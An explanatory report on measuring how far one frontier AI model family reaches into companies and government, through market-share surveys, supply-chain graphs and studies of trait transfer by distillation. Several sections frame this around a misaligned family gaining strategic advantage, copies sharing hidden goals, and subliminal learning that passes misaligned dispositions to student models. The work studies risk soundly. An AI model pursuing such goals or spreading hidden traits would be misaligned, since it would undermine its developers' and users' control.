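# The cross-sector footprint of a single frontier AI model family

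## What a model family is and what counts as its footprint

An AI model family is a group of models that one developer makes with shared training methods, and often with shared weights or training data. Examples include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. A family's footprint is the part of an economy's or government's work that relies on it. Outsiders find the footprint hard to see because many organisations use a model through another company's product. They also find it hard to add up because a model that suggests wording for an email and a model that moves money both count as "in use".

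### From weights to a bank's help desk

A language model is, physically, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and they stay fixed until the developer trains the model again. A version is a release of the model under a name, such as Claude Fable 5.2. An instance is a running copy, and one version can have many instances at once. Copying a model costs almost nothing compared with training it, so a developer can spread the cost of training over millions of instances, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out. In September 2026, OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at the same time on a single mathematical problem, according to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026).

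Customers of the leading closed models never hold the weights. Their software sends requests over the internet and receives answers through an application programming interface (API), an agreed format for such exchanges. The developer may run the API itself, or a cloud company may resell access. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page, lists the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Anthropic's own platform. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers banks models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and others through a single endpoint, the address to which software sends requests.

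The online bank bunq illustrates these layers. In December 2023 it replaced the search function in its app with an assistant called Finn, which has since become the first point of contact for customer support. *How bunq's Finn Evolved From AI Search to a Multilingual Financial Assistant* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Finn uses Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for renting models. A customer who asks Finn about a failed payment is therefore using bunq's product, which runs on Anthropic's model through Amazon's service. This is embedded use, in which the model reaches the customer inside another company's service.

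A deployment is an organisation's ongoing use of a model for a defined task, with set data access and permissions. Finn's support work is one deployment, however many instances are running. A single question can use several instances, because an orchestrating program passes the request to a primary agent, which can call specialist agents to analyse transactions or look up an account.

Published figures for how much of bunq's support Claude handles differ. bunq puts Finn's share at around 97% of support activity, with harder cases going to human specialists. Wilson notes that AWS's case study gives two figures for the fully automated share, more than 82% and 70%, and warns against comparing these figures without matching definitions. None of them measures authority, meaning what a deployed model can do without a person approving each action. Anthropic describes Finn as able to investigate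 issues, process documents and execute complex banking operations when a user asks. In such cases the customer has asked for the result but may not have approved every step, so a count of authority has to specify whether the request counts as approval.

### Three places to draw the line

The narrowest boundary includes only products that run identical weights. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it described them as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It reported a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5's would be similar. It suspended access to both later that month and then restored it. This boundary suits questions about a single shared fault, or about what stops working when one version becomes unavailable.

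A deployment can cross even this boundary, because some requests go to other models. When Fable 5's filters flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average at launch. With Fable 5.2, by default, flagged security questions go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions go to Opus 5, so a customer who bought only Fable 5.2 may be using three models.

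A wider boundary includes all of one developer's related versions: Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and the Opus and Sonnet models sold alongside them. "Family" on its own means this group. This boundary suits questions about shared causes further upstream, such as a flaw in a training method that recurs across versions or a company's decision to stop serving a type of customer.

Sibling models share an owner, but whether they would share a hidden goal is much less certain. An early debate about this, with little evidence on either side, took place in the comments on *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. One commenter expected alignment to depend heavily on fine-tuning, the further training that fits a model to a use, and expected fine-tuning to differ a great deal between tasks. The essay's author replied that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning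 mostly determines which task it does without changing its aims.

The widest boundary also includes derivative models made by others. Someone can train published weights further, or train a different model on the family's outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to distil Claude. This boundary is useful for estimating how far a trait might have spread. It is a poor guide to what would break if the family were withdrawn, because a derivative on someone else's computers keeps running after the original developer switches off its API.

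### Whether derivatives inherit traits

Including derivatives in a family's footprint makes sense only if they inherit more than skill. The main test of this is *Subliminal Learning*, by Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025). *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the design and repeats part of it. The experimenters give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls or a tendency to misaligned behaviour. The teacher then produces unrelated material, such as number sequences, code or reasoning steps, and a filter removes any reference to the trait. A "student" model trains on what is left. A control student trains on the same kind of material from a teacher without the trait, and both students then answer neutral questions.

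The student models picked up the trait. In the repeat, which used the open model Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers, while the student of a Trump-favouring teacher named him in about 78%. The effect was inconsistent, though. Students named some animals less often after training, and the model Ministral 8B showed almost no transfer.

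Cloud and colleagues found that transfer required the teacher and student to share a base model, the general-purpose model from which both start, or to be behaviourally matched. This is the most important finding for drawing a boundary. Their theoretical explanation is that training on a teacher's outputs pushes a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested that condition on the small open models Pythia and OLMo. They separately varied the random numbers from which training starts, the order of the training data, the model size and the architecture, and counted how often a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control.

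| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting numbers, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting numbers, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer can therefore happen without a shared base, but it is weak. The percentages come from a sweep over many training settings on models hundreds of times smaller than commercial ones, so they don't show how often transfer happens in practice. Their order is more informative, and it is also relevant to the developer-wide boundary. A new version that continues from its predecessor's weights resembles the top row, while one that the developer trains from scratch may be closer to the fourth.

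A learned skill behaves in much the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points after training on answers to ordinary instructions, written by a teacher that counted better and shared its base model. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that subliminal learning disappeared under full retraining, which updates all of a model's weights. It appeared only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Five months later, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected part of that result. With some 25,800 examples, a student trained with the smallest add-on named cats as its favourite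 animal 87% of the time, compared with only 3% after full retraining, which agrees with the earlier paper. But full retraining did transfer the preference when students had far more data, so a company that builds a derivative on a large scale can't assume it will avoid the effect.

Traits can also outlast several rounds of copying. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built chains in which each model wrote number sequences to train the next, which always started as a fresh copy of the same base model. Teachers with an implanted preference for owls mentioned them in every answer, first-generation students in 55.6% of answers and tenth-generation students in 21.1%. The researchers had picked two of their three chains because those teachers produced a lot of usable data, so the rate of decay should not be taken as typical. The same weights can also produce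 different visible behaviour. When the researchers removed the standard instructions that precede a conversation, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls altogether, though a measurement of their internal activity still detected the preference.

On this evidence, models that others train further from a family's own weights belong inside the boundary whenever the question is about traits. Models distilled onto a different base are better counted separately, as an upper limit. They should still be counted because the experiments deliberately made transfer difficult by removing everything relevant to the trait. People have no reason to filter this way in ordinary distillation, and a student can learn a disposition from text that openly displays it. Feng and colleagues describe a related experiment in which preferences crossed between families through filtered everyday answers,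 and later work attributed the crossing to faint traces of meaning that a careful reader could often spot. Text may not even be needed, since *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait passed from a judge model to a student that saw only the judge's scores.

### Adoption, share, action and dependence

With the boundary settled, there are still four different things to measure. An invented town with ten equally important functions, such as payments, payroll and water, can illustrate them. Eight of the functions use some form of AI, so total adoption is 80%. One family, A, serves four of those eight, so its share of AI use is 50%. In two of those four, A can act without a person approving each step, which makes its action footprint 20% of the town's functions. Three of A's four functions could not replace it within a week, so its dependence footprint at one week is 30%.

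How much authority an organization gives a model can easily differ from how much it depends on that model. A model that drafts every letter in a benefits office may have no authority, yet the office might take months to manage without it. A trading firm can give a model wide authority while keeping a rival's model ready to take over the same afternoon. Such swaps should be simpler when a reseller offers models through a common endpoint, although the buyer still has to retest everything built around the old model. Functions also differ in importance, so an estimate has to give some more weight than others.

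Now suppose a rival developer wins the two functions that had used no AI. Total adoption rises to 100% and A's share falls to 40%, but neither of A's footprints changes.

### The claim about advantage

The central claim about footprints, generalised from the town example, is that a misaligned family's strategic advantage depends on what that family reaches, not on how much AI exists. A system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Strategic advantage is the ability to achieve such goals, and keep them in place, despite resistance from people and other AI systems.

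If A were misaligned, it would gain nothing from the rival's two new contracts unless the rival's model shared its goals or A could take control of that model. The argument depends on copies of A working toward the same goals, and there are reasons to doubt that they always would. Lo and Zhao stress that instances of one lineage share weights and infrastructure and so can fail together, but in their model natural selection can favour a lineage that mixes behaviour helpful to humans with behaviour that serves only its own replication. The LessWrong commenter made the point more sharply, arguing that even identical systems can conflict if each one's goals refer to itself, for example if each copy's goal is to be the one that keeps running.

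The argument also assumes that rival model families don't add to the risk. Hammond and colleagues list homogeneity among the risks of multi-agent systems, but they also warn that errors that are acceptable in isolation could compound across a network of agents, which could happen even if the agents had different makers. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* partly supports the claim about footprints, because it tracks the uncooperative share of AI labour instead of the total amount. It sets a high-risk line at 10%, which it describes as somewhat arbitrary. But this share would count two families together even if they had gone wrong separately, for unrelated reasons, while under the claim about footprints they add up only if they can work together.

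## Measuring a family's share of direct use

Estimates from around the start of 2026 put Anthropic's share of the AI market anywhere from under 1% to 48%, mainly because they count different things. All cover direct use, in which the customer knows which developer's model it is using. They give results by developer, so a "share" here includes all of one company's related versions.

### What each measure counts

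Spending and revenue measure the same money, and both give extra weight to expensive models. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) tracks what US businesses spend on AI through the records of Ramp, a company that issues corporate cards and pays bills. In September 2026, 67.7% of that spending went to the developers' top models. At about the same time, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), top models processed 45% of the tokens, the short pieces of text by which developers measure and charge for use. Businesses were therefore paying roughly two and a half times as much per token for top models as for the rest. A family that sells mostly top models will look bigger by revenue than by tokens processed.

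Tokens come closer to measuring the amount of work done, but each developer sees only its own. Outsiders have to rely on routers, services that pass requests on to many developers' models and publish the totals. Chinese open models had more than 60% of tokens on routers such as OpenRouter by July 2026, according to Huxiu's *国产大模型到底在多大程度上冲击了Anthropic?* (2026). The article says this overstates their position because router totals leave out large companies' direct contracts, purchases through cloud companies and subscriptions to closed products. A survey for the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), put Chinese open models at 1% of US enterprises' API use. The two figures are about eight months apart, but growth in that time is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that only 5.8%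 of businesses that spend on AI used platforms such as OpenRouter in June 2026.

Counts of users and website visits mostly measure consumer use. Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption Snapshot April 2026* (2026) gives Meta 1.2 billion monthly users and OpenAI and Google 1 billion each, but does not list Anthropic separately. AIMultiple's *LLM Market Share* gives ChatGPT and Gemini about 80% of visits to chat services in July 2026. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT at around 79% and Claude at under 1%. These figures are a poor measure of work inside organisations, because a program that calls a model through an API never visits a website. When bunq's assistant uses Claude to answer a customer, for example, the exchange doesn't count as a visit to Anthropic's site.

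Customer counts measure the share of organisations that pay a developer any amount. They help estimate how many organisations a fault or a withdrawal would affect. But a firm with one $20 subscription counts the same as a firm that runs thousands of agents. In October 2026 the median business in Ramp's data spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while the median business in the top 1% spent $10,200. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

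None of the measures in this list shows how much authority a model has. Tully and colleagues found in November 2025 that only 16% of enterprise deployments were true agents, which plan and carry out actions and adapt to the results. Most of the spending they divided between developers therefore went to more limited systems. Agents have spread since then, but shares of spending still don't show which family has more of them.

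### Estimates that appear to conflict

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of large companies by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm like Menlo. SaaStr (2026) repeats figures from the research firm Enterprise Technology Research (ETR) that the *Wall Street Journal* first reported. Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption and Revenue Snapshot* (2026) estimates each AI company's worldwide revenue. The table compares these sources with Ramp's payment records.

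| Source | Sample | What the percentages divide | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Business interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues | 495 decision-makers at US enterprises that use AI, November 2025 | API spending, estimated from reported workloads | 40% | 27% | 21% | Menlo invests in Anthropic |
| Wang and colleagues | 100 executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million, published January 2026 | Spending on models | – | about 56% | – | a16z invests in OpenAI |
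| ETR, via SaaStr | About 500 respondents, March 2026 | Firms that use a model and plan to keep it | 48% | 56% | 40% | Sells research |
| Counterpoint Research | Companies worldwide, first quarter of 2026 | Revenue | 31.4% | 29.0% | 12.1% | Sells research |
| Kharazian | US businesses that use Ramp, October 2026 | Firms that pay the developer | 44.8% | 40.6% | – | Ramp sells payment services |

Some of the figures conflict because they use different denominators. ETR counts a firm that spends 90% of its budget on Claude and 10% on GPT once for each, so OpenAI can lead in customers and trail in spending. Counterpoint's shares are lower than Menlo's partly because its total is worldwide and includes Chinese companies. Counterpoint also lists Microsoft separately, with 7.2% of revenue, although Microsoft's assistants run partly on OpenAI's models.

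The disagreement between Menlo and a16z is harder to dismiss. Both estimate how enterprises divided their spending in late 2025, and each ranks a company it has invested in as the leader. Differences in whom they surveyed could produce this result without any dishonesty. The a16z survey covered only large companies and excluded AI coding startups, which are heavy buyers of Claude. Menlo weighted its answers by the scale of both enterprise and startup applications, and counted only use through APIs. Still, each firm chose whom to survey, which leaves room for its financial interest to affect the result. Wang and colleagues at a16z disclose the investment and say that their respondents were not a random sample. As a check, they cite a panel of about 1,000 companies from the data firm Yipit, in which around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic. The panel supports their own customer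 counts of 78% and 44%, but it can't confirm their estimate that OpenAI received 56% of spending, because it counts users rather than dollars.

Company accounts should settle questions about revenue, but so far they have done so only for Anthropic. Its filing for a stock market listing, as summarised in Sacra's *Anthropic*, shows revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Counterpoint estimates that Anthropic was already ahead of OpenAI in the first quarter, while *Wall Street Journal* figures, repeated in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026), show Anthropic moving ahead in the second. If Counterpoint's share for Anthropic corresponds to the $4.7 billion in the filing, its gap between the two companies is only about $0.4 billion, so a modest error in its estimate for OpenAI would reverse the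 order.

Payment records don't rely on people remembering or guessing what their company uses, but their coverage is incomplete. Ramp's data come from more than 70,000 US companies, but Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, points out that these lean towards technology and leave out large enterprises that manage their spending elsewhere. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) adds that Ramp's index misses free tools, AI features inside other software and how intensively firms use what they buy.

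These gaps affect some families much more than others. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that only 4.5% of its businesses paid Google for AI in January 2026, yet two months later ETR found 40% of firms using Gemini. SaaStr attributes Gemini's growth to Google products that companies already buy, such as office software. Claude's customers may be undercounted too. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September came through Amazon's and Google's clouds. A business that buys Claude only this way pays the cloud company, so a search for payments to Anthropic could miss it.

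### Why customer shares exceed 100%

ETR's figures for OpenAI, Claude and Gemini, together with 7% for xAI's Grok, add up to 151% because firms use more than one supplier. In Ramp's data for October 2026, the shares of businesses paying Anthropic and OpenAI added up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% paid for any AI. At least 28.6% of businesses therefore paid both, which is nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's customers. The overlap is greater among the heaviest users. Of the businesses on model-serving platforms in June, 93.2% also used Anthropic, 85.8% used OpenAI and 96.4% used at least one of them, so 82.6% used both. Among the large companies that a16z surveyed, 81% were using or testing at least three model families, up from 68% in the previous survey.

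A company with a second supplier has already done part of the work of switching, since it has signed a contract and its staff know the other product. Leaving the first supplier may also be legally easy. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprise customers who pay according to how much they use. Sacra describes companies shifting work between OpenAI and Anthropic as new releases change which model does a task best. The legal software company Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market.

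Yet a company can have several suppliers without having a ready replacement for any of them. Wang and colleagues found OpenAI ahead in chatbots and customer support, and Anthropic in software development and data analysis. A bank that writes code with Claude and answers customers with GPT has two suppliers, but if either model became unavailable, the bank would have to adapt and test the other for work it has never done there. The 81% figure also includes models that companies were only testing. Wang and colleagues report that switching costs are rising, and that many OpenAI customers keep older models because they work well enough. Anthropic offers discounts to customers who sign non-cancellable multi-year contracts with minimum spending.

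A supplier count therefore can't give the dependence footprint, and none of these surveys asks how long a replacement would take.

### The concentration index

Economists summarise how far a few companies dominate a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or concentration index. It is the sum of the squared market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Each s is one company's share, written as a fraction. Squaring makes large companies count for more. With Menlo's shares, the three leaders contribute 0.40² + 0.27² + 0.21² = 0.160 + 0.073 + 0.044 = 0.277. Smaller companies hold the remaining 12%. They would add 0.014 if one company held all of it and almost nothing if many shared it, so the index is about 0.28. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration, in this case 3.6.

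Other measures of share give quite different results. For example, a16z's respondents expected 53% of their 2026 spending to go to OpenAI and 18% each to Anthropic and Google, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*.

| Shares used | Concentration index | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies' expected spending in 2026, from EMARKETER | 0.35 | 2.9 |
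| US enterprise API spending, late 2025, from Tully and colleagues | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| Worldwide revenue, first quarter of 2026, from Counterpoint Research | 0.21 | 4.8 |
| Worldwide monthly users, April 2026, from Counterpoint Research | 0.16 | 6.1 |

The choice of measure more than doubles the index. The estimates also differ in date and geography, but Counterpoint's two are both worldwide and at most a few months apart, and the index is still about a quarter higher when calculated from revenue instead of users. Customer shares don't work in the formula. ETR's add up to 151%, so they would give an index of 0.71, which is close to a monopoly.

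The index also doesn't show which company is largest. In Menlo's figures for 2023, OpenAI had 50%, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%, which puts the index at 0.27 or higher. By late 2025 the index was almost the same, but a different company had the largest share. A family's own share is more useful than a summary of the whole market for judging what that family could reach if it were misaligned.

### How quickly the leader changed

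Menlo Ventures' surveys show OpenAI losing its lead within two years. Willison (2024) quotes the 2024 survey, and the *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) recorded the change of leader. Ramp's records show the same reversal later, in *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) and *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*.

| Date | Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
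| End of 2023 | Menlo, enterprise market | 50% | 12% |
| Late 2024 | Menlo, enterprise market | 34% | 24% |
| Mid-2025 | Menlo, enterprise market | 25% | 32% |
| November 2025 | Menlo, enterprise market | 27% | 40% |
| October 2025 | Ramp, paying businesses | 35.8% | 14.3% |
| April 2026 | Ramp, paying businesses | 32.3% | 34.4% |
| June 2026 | Ramp, paying businesses | 39.5% | 42.4% |
| October 2026 | Ramp, paying businesses | 40.6% | 44.8% |

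Anthropic took the lead by mid-2025 in Menlo's estimates, in April 2026 among the businesses in Ramp's data, and in the first or second quarter of 2026 by revenue. OpenAI still led in ETR's data in March 2026, though Claude's share of firms had risen from 21% to 48% in a year. Anthropic has always been far behind the leader in number of users.

Neither series is perfectly consistent. Menlo's survey had 150 respondents in mid-2025 (BigDATAwire, *Menlo Ventures Report*, 2025) and 495 that November, so OpenAI's rise from 25% to 27% may not be real. In Ramp's data, both companies jump by about seven points between April and May 2026, the month before the June figures in the table. This looks more like a revision of the data than a month of growth. It has little effect on the gap between the two companies, but it makes comparisons of their levels before and after the jump unreliable.

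A provider's share can also fall without customers leaving. BigDATAwire reports that enterprise spending on language models rose from $3.5 billion in late 2024 to $8.4 billion by mid-2025. Applied to those totals, Menlo's market-share figures imply that spending on OpenAI grew from about $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion while its share fell from 34% to 25%. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that major launches coincided with growth in the whole market, and that little of it came at rivals' expense. Much of Anthropic's gain could therefore have come from new work, so the change of leader is weak evidence that organisations can quickly replace a model in work that already depends on it.

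A single survey used to estimate a footprint goes out of date within months. Anthropic's share of Ramp's businesses more than doubled in the six months to April 2026, before the apparent revision. The ranking of companies could change again. In October, businesses' spending on tokens grew by 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic, while the share of businesses paying SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. Individual versions are replaced even faster. Three-quarters of Anthropic's customers in the a16z survey were running Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, but by November 2026 the company's main models were Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5.

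Even an up-to-date share can understate how much a family's use has grown if the whole market has grown too. Between June and October 2026, Anthropic's share of Ramp's businesses rose by only 2.4 percentage points, but its revenue in the third quarter was 47% higher than in the second. Because prices fell, the amount of text its models processed probably grew even more.

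## Finding the model inside other companies' products

Data on direct purchases miss organisations that use a model through another company's product. For example, the Cybersecurity Operations Center at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used a tool from Andesite AI. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reports that the department disclosed that the tool ran on "AWS Bedrock (via Claude Sonnet)". The VA could therefore use Claude without buying anything from Anthropic.

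### From Claude Sonnet to the VA's analysts

Andesite's tool works on top of a customer's existing security systems. When an analyst investigates an alert, the tool gathers data from those systems and sends requests to Amazon's Bedrock service, where Claude Sonnet generates answers. The analyst sees the results in Andesite's product. Andesite (2026) says the tool automates investigations while people make every critical decision. If so, the model has little authority in this deployment, though it may receive a lot of sensitive data.

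Each party holds records of only part of this chain. Most of those records are private, so the table gives what they probably contain.

| Party | Probable contents of its records | Claude's name |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Income from Amazon for the use of its models | Present, but not linked to the VA |
| AWS | Requests to Claude Sonnet, and charges to the account that sent them | Present, probably under Andesite's account |
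| Andesite | Its requests to Bedrock and its contract with the VA | Present, and linked to the VA |
| VA purchasing staff | A contract with Andesite or a reseller | Possibly absent |
| VA public inventory of AI uses | The task, the vendor and the model | Present, without a version number |

Therefore, of all the records in the chain, only Andesite's private ones would connect a customer with the model in detail. Its public listing on AWS Marketplace, where companies sell software to Amazon's cloud customers, credits a "proprietary decision fabric" and mentions no outside model. Its March 2026 announcement that it had gained FedRAMP High status, a US government security approval for cloud services, mentions neither Claude nor Bedrock. Its *Privacy Policy* describes the companies that receive personal data mostly by category, such as "cloud service providers".

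Knowing that a product uses Bedrock doesn't identify the model either. AWS's *Accelerating government innovation* announces that both Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama are approved for sensitive government work on the service. Bills may not reflect usage. Andesite's listing, for example, offers prices based on outcomes instead of tokens, so a customer on those terms could double its use of Claude without a matching change in its bill.

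The link became public only because the VA had to publish it. A 2020 executive order requires most federal agencies to release inventories of their AI uses, according to Nextgov's *VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026). The VA's 2025 inventory has 367 entries, of which 138 were in use, according to MeriTalk. FedScoop notes that the inventories leave out the Department of Defense. Andesite also offers its tool to the military, through a platform run by another company, Second Front Systems (Andesite, 2025). If the military's copy also runs on Claude, it won't appear in any inventory.

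### Supply chains as graphs

Researchers describe chains like this one as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. In the VA's case, the arrows run from Claude Sonnet to Bedrock, from Bedrock to Andesite's tool, and from the tool to the VA. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) was the first large map of this kind for general-purpose models. By March 2023 it included 64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications from 63 organisations, with 356 dependencies between them. For example, Microsoft's search engine, Bing, depended on GPT-4.

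*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) formally represents these relationships as a directed graph. Everything reachable by following the arrows forward from a model is its descendant, and everything upstream of a product is its ancestor. An organisation usually knows its direct suppliers and perhaps their suppliers, but not the whole graph. Claude is three steps upstream of the VA, so a department that could see only two steps would find Bedrock but not Claude. Hopkins and colleagues also point out that an upstream change can break a downstream product, and that the product's maker may be unable to reverse the change.

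A model family's reach consists of all its users, whether they use it directly or through another company's product. A graph of these connections is a better starting point than a list of sales because it counts each user once, however many paths lead to it, but the connections are hard to find.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt so far. It searched for news about 36 model providers, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents. After filtering, its map has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. The map can show indirect use that a developer's customer list would omit. For instance, one link records that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, accessed OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's cloud.

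The extraction seems fairly accurate. When the researchers checked 50 random relationships by hand, 45 were right in every detail they examined, one had the wrong status, and four had sources that could no longer be checked. Coverage is the bigger problem. About 80% of the relationships appear in only one document, which suggests that many others appear in none, and the researchers acknowledge that public documents omit private deals. Their searches also used words such as "partnership", "agreement" and "acquisition", which are good for finding deals that companies wanted to announce. Such searches would find Panther, a security company, more easily than Andesite, because Anthropic advertises Panther's use of Claude through Bedrock in *Panther launches AI security teams can trust*.

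Counting downstream organisations in this map would also overstate a model family's reach. Anthropic has 924 organisations within two supply links downstream, OpenAI has 852, Amazon has 1,018 and the chipmaker NVIDIA has 1,017. The numbers are close because the map shows organisations, not models. If Anthropic supplies Amazon and Amazon supplies a retailer, the retailer counts as two steps from Anthropic even if it rents only storage. The map could identify Claude's users only if each link specified what was supplied. Cen and colleagues label links by type, so a researcher can filter for model supply, but even then a link from Amazon to a customer may involve Llama rather than Claude.

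The map is a poor guide to concentration for a related reason. It counts documented relationships, so a pilot project can count as much as a contract worth billions. For links about models, Cen and colleagues calculate a concentration index of 0.036, equivalent to about 28 companies with equal shares, while the market shares in the previous section gave 0.16 to 0.35. They expect that weighting by revenue would raise the index.

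*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a narrower study but gives a clearer view of which models are inside products. It documents 30 widely used agents that can act with limited supervision and reports that nearly all of them rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Elsewhere it says only that a majority do. The weaker wording may be safer, since five of the 30 come from companies incorporated in China, and the paper finds that Chinese developers run their own models. The sample also leaves out agents built for one field, such as Andesite's, and counts each product once regardless of how many people use it. The index does establish that agents bought from different vendors often rely on the same few models.

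### Why routes cannot be added

Suppose surveys find that a family reaches 40% of firms directly, 25% through cloud companies and 50% through other companies' products. These add up to 115% because some firms are counted more than once, which is also why customer shares exceed 100%. Even a single deployment can be counted twice. For example, the VA's security tool is both another company's product and a use of Amazon's cloud.

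The right figure is the union, the share of firms that at least one route reaches. If the routes are independent, so that using one makes a firm neither more nor less likely to use another, the calculation starts with the firms that each route misses:

Share reached = 1 − (0.60 × 0.75 × 0.50) = 1 − 0.225 = 77.5%

If we don't know how much the three routes overlap, the share of firms using the model through at least one of them could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. It would be 50% if every direct and cloud customer also uses one of the products. It could reach 100% because the shares for the three routes add up to more than 100%.

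The assumption of independence could be wrong in either direction. Firms that use a lot of AI tend to use it in several ways, which would make the overlap larger than chance. In Ramp's data, for example, 93% of model-serving platforms' customers also used Anthropic. But a firm that already rents Claude from Amazon has little reason to buy the same service from Anthropic, which would make the overlap smaller. The table shows how much the assumption matters.

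| Assumption about overlap | Share of firms reached |
|---|---|
| Every direct and cloud customer also uses a product | 50% |
| 93% of cloud customers also buy directly, and product use is independent | 71% |
| All three routes are independent | 77.5% |
| No firm buys both directly and through a cloud, and product use is independent | 82.5% |
| As little overlap as possible | 100% |

Better data on overlap would help more than a more precise figure for any one route. If a survey found that 30% of firms used the family both directly and inside a product, those two routes would reach 40 + 50 − 30 = 60% of firms. The cloud route could add up to 25 points, so the total would be between 60% and 85%, instead of between 50% and 100%. A survey that asked the same firms about all three routes could measure the total without assuming how much they overlap. But many firms don't know what is inside the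 products they use, so they couldn't answer that part of the survey.

Even an accurate union, like a customer count, measures only how widely a model family has spread. Measuring the family's footprint also requires weighting the entries by importance and authority.

### Products that switch models or don't name them

Many products use several models, which complicates the graph. The US State Department's internal chatbot, StateChat, which draws on Palantir's software, ran on multiple models including Claude, according to a source who spoke to FedScoop. Cen and colleagues report that IBM rents OpenAI's models when a client's application needs a larger one. In the agent index, nine of the 30 products let users choose between models from different developers, and all nine are tools for businesses.

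When a product automatically chooses among model families, its use of Claude has to be measured as a share of requests, and probably only the vendor knows that share. Even a known share can mislead, because if Claude handles only one request in ten, those could be the requests that cheaper models can't handle. Some products choose automatically within a single family. HubSpot's Breeze agents, which businesses use for sales and customer service, support only OpenAI's models, so an outsider could attribute all of their work to the GPT family even without knowing which version handled it.

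Vendors can also switch models without changing anything the customer sees. The VA's inventory reflects one point in 2025, and Andesite could have switched models since then without changing its listing. NASA's inventory for the same year lists Claude Sonnet 3.5 for two chatbots, although most of Anthropic's large customers had moved to version 4.5 by January 2026. Either NASA was using an old model or its entry was out of date, and the inventory alone doesn't show which. A researcher would need dated records with version numbers to count the organisations affected by a faulty version, but the VA's entry has no version number.

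European data protection law has made it common for software companies to publish a list of subprocessors, the outside companies that handle customers' personal data for them. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, includes Anthropic, Google and Amazon in its *List of Subprocessors* and gives an optional AI feature as a purpose for each. The list narrows the search to a few developers, but a customer can't tell from it which model handles its data, how much work each supplier does, or whether the AI feature that Amazon supplies runs on Claude.

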